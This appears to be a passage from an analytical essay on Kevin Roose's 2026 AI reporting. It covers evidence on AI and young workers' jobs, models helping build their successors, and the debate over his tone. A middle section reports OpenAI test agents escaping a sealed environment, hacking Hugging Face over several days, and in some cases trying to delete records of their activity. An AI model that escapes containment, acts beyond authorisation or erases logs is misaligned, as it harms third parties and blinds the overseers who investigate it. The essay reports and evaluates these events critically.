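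Iscenko and Curto Millet, both economists at Google, blamed interest rates for most of the decline. Job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT came out. Nearly half of the fall in software and customer service, the two occupations the Stanford team highlighted, had happened by June 2023, before many large companies could have reorganised their work around a chatbot.

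Nine days before the episode, the Stanford economists replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that the jobs most exposed to AI were on average less sensitive to interest rates, which counts against the rival explanation. But they conceded that when they compared workers within the same firm, to remove the effect of a company's general hiring cuts, the decline among exposed young workers became noticeable only in 2024. They attributed the fall for young developers in particular to "various factors", so treating Roose's 20% as the effect of AI goes beyond what the economists who measured the fall claimed.

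Later evidence has strengthened the case that AI is part of the cause. The best evidence is a study by Raymond, of MIT, and Dillon, of Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells its coding assistant, Copilot. They studied 5,414 companies that were already GitHub customers. Each company's contract review dates were set before Copilot existed, and companies were more likely to adopt the tool once their review was due. Comparing firms with earlier and later reviews is therefore close to an experiment. Among firms that adopted Copilot because of a review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones held steady and departures didn't rise.

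The Google economists were partly right too. Raymond and Dillon estimate that wider economic troubles account for at least half of the drop in technical hiring since 2022. Their data end in June 2025, so they mostly reflect the use of a tool that completes lines of code and answers questions. Agents like the one Roose demonstrated may have a larger effect.

The Stanford team's figures have worsened since the broadcast. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, estimated that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was 19% below the level it would have reached had it kept pace with employment in less exposed ones, up from a 15% gap a year earlier. This measure covers many occupations, so it isn't an update of Roose's 20%. The researchers still call the pattern descriptive, and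 the gap shrinks when they account for education. They found no sign of job losses across the economy as a whole.

### Models that build their successors

Roose also told Kitroeff that AI models were helping to build the models that would replace them. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which a system helps engineers make a better system, which then helps more with the next one. Coding agents are well suited to this because so much AI research consists of writing software and running experiments with it. DeepSeek, the subject of the earlier episode, had already done a modest form of this when it improved V3's reasoning by training it on material from one of its R1 models.

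Roose said it was "irresponsible to sugarcoat" this, a clear change from two years earlier, when he had wanted someone to unleash AI a little. He expected much better agents but refused to predict beyond about six months. That limit was sensible, because if models speed up the work of improving models, past progress is a poor guide to the pace of the next year.

He was right about the agents. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. That is a much better test than making a website for a podcast. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Nearly six projects in ten still fell short, so a client who can't tell in advance which ones will has to check them all.

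Amodei's warning, which Roose repeated, is harder to judge. In May 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, or by May 2030. The decline in junior hiring is consistent with that prediction, but it is far from half. Payroll in computer systems design, the industry most directly exposed to language models, has fallen from its late-2022 peak, according to *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026). But total payroll hadn't fallen by the first quarter of 2026, and across industries greater exposure to AI wasn't associated with a decline. That broader result is consistent with AI having no effect on jobs, but also with an effect that began with graduates who weren't hired, since they never appear on a payroll.

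## Warning of loss of control: the September 2026 episode and the dispute over his tone

In February 2026 Roose showed listeners what an AI agent could build on request. His next known interview on The Daily, *A.I. Is Outsmarting Its Creators*, aired on 3 September and ran for 40 minutes, ten more than the February episode. According to the programme's description, he discussed AI that had acted without authorisation and his own "dwindling sense of techno-optimism".

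### The attack on Hugging Face

An attack on Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share AI models and data, prompted the episode. In the summer of 2026 the company detected an intruder that stole data and carried out other unauthorised activity over several days, according to PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026). Hugging Face alerted the FBI and wrote on its website that the attack was "different from anything we had handled before". The intruder turned out to be a large group of OpenAI's agents.

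OpenAI had been testing how well its agents could hack. The test was meant to stay inside a sealed environment, but hundreds of agents got out onto the internet and coordinated to break into Hugging Face, as PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* reported. Some of them tried to delete records of what they had done. Anthropic and Meta had had similar incidents with their own agents.

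Lay accounts differed on whether the agents had obeyed orders. PBS reported that they hacked another company without being told to. In *Mainstream*, a Double Tap podcast episode about the breach, Steven Scott thought the AI "was just following instructions" and found that scary. Both are partly right, because OpenAI wanted the agents to hack, but only within the test, and it hadn't told them to attack Hugging Face. The people who set an agent's goal may not have foreseen or permitted every step it takes. "Unauthorised" is therefore a safer word than "rogue", which suggests the agents had turned against OpenAI.

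The AI evaluation group METR and the research group Redwood Research soon carried out a short independent investigation of the incident. Ajeya Cotra, who studies loss-of-control risks at METR, was one of its three authors and discussed it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel two days before Roose's episode. Patel (2026) ran the interview, *Ajeya Cotra*, under the line "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". A warning shot here is a failure that does limited damage and leaves time to prevent a worse one.

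As the details came out, Congress proposed an AI "kill switch", according to Newton's newsletter, Platformer. The bill became known as the AI Kill Switch Act. The ability to shut agents down would help only after somebody had noticed what they were doing, and at Hugging Face the unauthorised activity went on for days.

### The title and the description

The episode's title could fit either a careful explanation or a frightening one. The title and description show the subject and something of Roose's mood, but not which claims he made on his own authority, which he attributed to researchers, what he called uncertain or whether he recommended any remedy.

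The word "outsmarting" in the title goes further than the established fact, which is that the agents got out of a place where OpenAI meant to keep them. Whether they outsmarted anyone depends on how well OpenAI had built that place, which was the main point of dispute that week. The title also presents the creators as the losers, although the company that lost data was Hugging Face.

Roose had offered his own reactions as evidence since his sleepless night over Sydney, and he did so again in describing his fading optimism. A change in his general outlook is harder for listeners to use than a reaction to one conversation. They learn that a well-connected reporter has become more worried, which is worth knowing, but they can't judge whether he is right to worry without hearing what he had expected of AI systems and what the systems did instead.

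### What he has written and said elsewhere

Roose had expressed this worry before. In a March 2025 Times column, *Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready.*, he wrote that he expected that by 2026 or 2027, if not sooner, at least one company would claim to have built artificial general intelligence. He thought most people and institutions were unprepared, and that sceptics who dismissed the progress were giving them a false sense of security. His argument for preparing didn't depend on AI turning out badly.

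By the autumn of 2026 his language was stronger. "We are faced with very intelligent, charming sociopaths", he said in an interview for CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI*, published on 1 October. The remark, which CBS presented as his view of AI, quickly conveys that a chatbot's pleasant manner is no evidence that it will behave well once it has tools. But a sociopath has motives, knows that other people get hurt and doesn't care, and nobody has established that this is true of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. In 2023 Roose was careful to write that Sydney was not sentient, but a headline is too short to include that kind of qualification.

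Three weeks later, he and Newton set out their position at length to launch their new podcast. They called it "AI realism" in *Introducing Machine Gods* (Newton and Roose, 2026). According to Newsroom America's summary, their promotional email defined this as taking the technology seriously without assuming that everyone is doomed.

The longer version is less neutral. Newton and Roose described a debate with two poles. One was sceptics such as Marcus and the linguist Emily Bender, who think that flaws in language models will keep them from anything like superintelligence. The other was accelerationists, who want the government to spread the technology as quickly as possible. Newton and Roose put people who expect a catastrophe at neither pole. They promised to take those warnings seriously and wrote that these people "have been right about a lot of things for a long time". AI realism is therefore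 much closer to the people issuing warnings than to the sceptics on how powerful AI may become, though it differs from the gloomiest of them in holding that "nothing is inevitable".

The two hosts offered listeners "considered uncertainty". They expected neither a preordained dystopia nor the utopia that some boosters promise, and they thought choices made over the next few years would decide the outcome. They also wanted room for good news. Journalists almost always ask what is bad about a development, they wrote, and if they can't also ask "what could go right?", their journalism is hollow and timid. The hosts' examples were listeners who had started building their own software and a program that had solved decades-old mathematical problems in an afternoon.

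They explained both poles partly by self-interest, saying that an academic may have spent a career on a rival approach to AI and an investor may own a lot of AI companies. That may be true, but it doesn't show that either is wrong, and the same suspicion could apply to the hosts. Roose had just published a book about the race to superintelligence, and it will sell better if readers think the race is real. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, according to a summary on StationLM. Newsroom America's *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026) reports that the podcast has funding from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, the Hewlett Foundation and Emerson Collective. The hosts said these funders would not influence editorial decisions.

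On 20 November Roose looked back over the year with David Remnick, the editor of The New Yorker, in a 32-minute radio interview. WNYC's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash* introduced the interview with subjects ranging from the part data centres played in the midterm elections to Anthropic's stock market debut. It listed human extinction in the same sentence as job losses and economic collapse. It also described rogue agents as something that happened "in experiments", which understates the Hugging Face attack, because the experiment was OpenAI's and Hugging Face had no part in it until the agents attacked.

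### The charge of repeating the companies' story

On the day The Daily released Roose's episode, PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026) presented a very different interpretation. The guest was Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. She thought it was wrong to focus on "rogue" machines. In remarks reproduced on AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, she blamed OpenAI for "sidelining very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented the incident. She argued that crediting the models with autonomy or intent was "a convenient framing" for the company because it excused OpenAI while making its products look extremely powerful.

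Khlaaf is persuasive about responsibility. OpenAI decided to run the test and built the environment that failed. Her argument holds even if every reported detail of the attack is true. It also counts against the title of the Daily episode, which presents AI as the actor and its makers as merely outwitted.

She gives less reason to stop worrying about the agents. If basic precautions would have contained them, one of the world's leading AI companies didn't take those precautions, and the incidents at Anthropic and Meta suggest that it was not alone. Weak containment also doesn't explain why some agents tried to delete the records. Those attempts don't prove intent, because human hackers routinely cover their tracks and a model trained on accounts of hacking could reproduce the habit without any wish to deceive. Either way, such attempts are a problem for investigators who depend on the records.

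Other critics have focused on the executives. In June 2026 Cal Newport, a computer science professor, called their warnings about their own products misleading in an interview for PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026). In November the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio made a broader argument on Tech Won't Save Us' *Don't Fear the "Rogue" AI* (2026). He and the host, Paris Marx, discussed how stories about all-powerful AI, and the regulations tech companies propose in response, make it harder to push for real solutions to the harm generative AI is already doing.

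Salvaggio has a point, because airtime is limited and forty minutes on runaway agents leaves less time for deepfakes. The complaint applies less to The Daily as a whole than to any one episode, since the show had devoted other interviews to chatbot users in distress and to the taking of training data.

These criticisms apply to Roose only if he passed on the companies' account without examining it, as Marcus had accused him of doing with Amodei. In this case he had other evidence. Hugging Face, as the victim, had no obvious reason to make OpenAI's models look impressive, and METR and Redwood had published their findings a week earlier. Cotra was already concerned about loss of control before the incident, but her account was not OpenAI's publicity.

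### The charge of being too mild

Some commentators wanted far more alarm. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation eleven days after the episode, Futrelle (2026) drew two lessons from the summer's reports: "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively." In August Matteo Wong had written *It May Be Time to Panic About AI* for The Atlantic, which he later discussed in WNYC's *When AI Models Go Rogue*. A "dwindling sense of techno-optimism" is mild by comparison, because it describes only how the guest feels, with no call for listeners to act.

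What A Day, another news podcast for a general audience, did ask its listeners to act. In early September it interviewed Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title sums up his view of superintelligence. In the show notes for the episode, *Why The Tech World Is Spooked About AI*, Crooked Media told listeners to call Congress and gave the number. Soares's position implies a clear course of action, but only for people who accept his premise, and many AI researchers who take the risk seriously are much less certain of disaster than he is.

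Newton and Roose's answer is that many of the worries people bring to them about AI come down to a feeling of losing power and agency, and that journalism with room only for panic makes that feeling worse. They recommended making things as part of the antidote, and reported that listeners had been inspired to try vibe coding. Building an app may well cheer people up, but it gives them no more say in how OpenAI tests its agents, whereas calling Congress gives them at least a little. The hosts also appeal to the choices "we collectively make" without naming any.

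Roose could be useful without campaigning for the AI Kill Switch Act by explaining what it would require, who opposes it and whether it would have protected Hugging Face. Listeners could then decide for themselves whether to call their lawmakers. He and Newton promised something close to this when they wrote that they would trust people to make up their own minds.

### "Doomer moments"

Newton and Roose wrote that they had "always resisted being doomer *journalists*" (emphasis theirs), but admitted in the same sentence that they had regularly had "doomer moments" over the previous four years. With the emphasis, they were distinguishing what they publish from how they feel.

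The September episode makes that distinction between Roose's mood and his journalism hard to maintain, because the producers advertised his feelings as part of the content in the episode's description. Listeners will reasonably take his loss of optimism as information about the danger.

Even so, his reply mostly holds for his work on The Daily. A doomer expects catastrophe, and someone can report a real attack or feel less hopeful without expecting one. His earlier interviews on ChatGPT, the new Bing and Claude Code all gave prominence to what the technology could do for people. The September episode fits less well with the other half of AI realism, the promise to ask what could go right. Nothing in its title or description suggests that it asked this, but he and Newton made the promise seven weeks later and for a different show.
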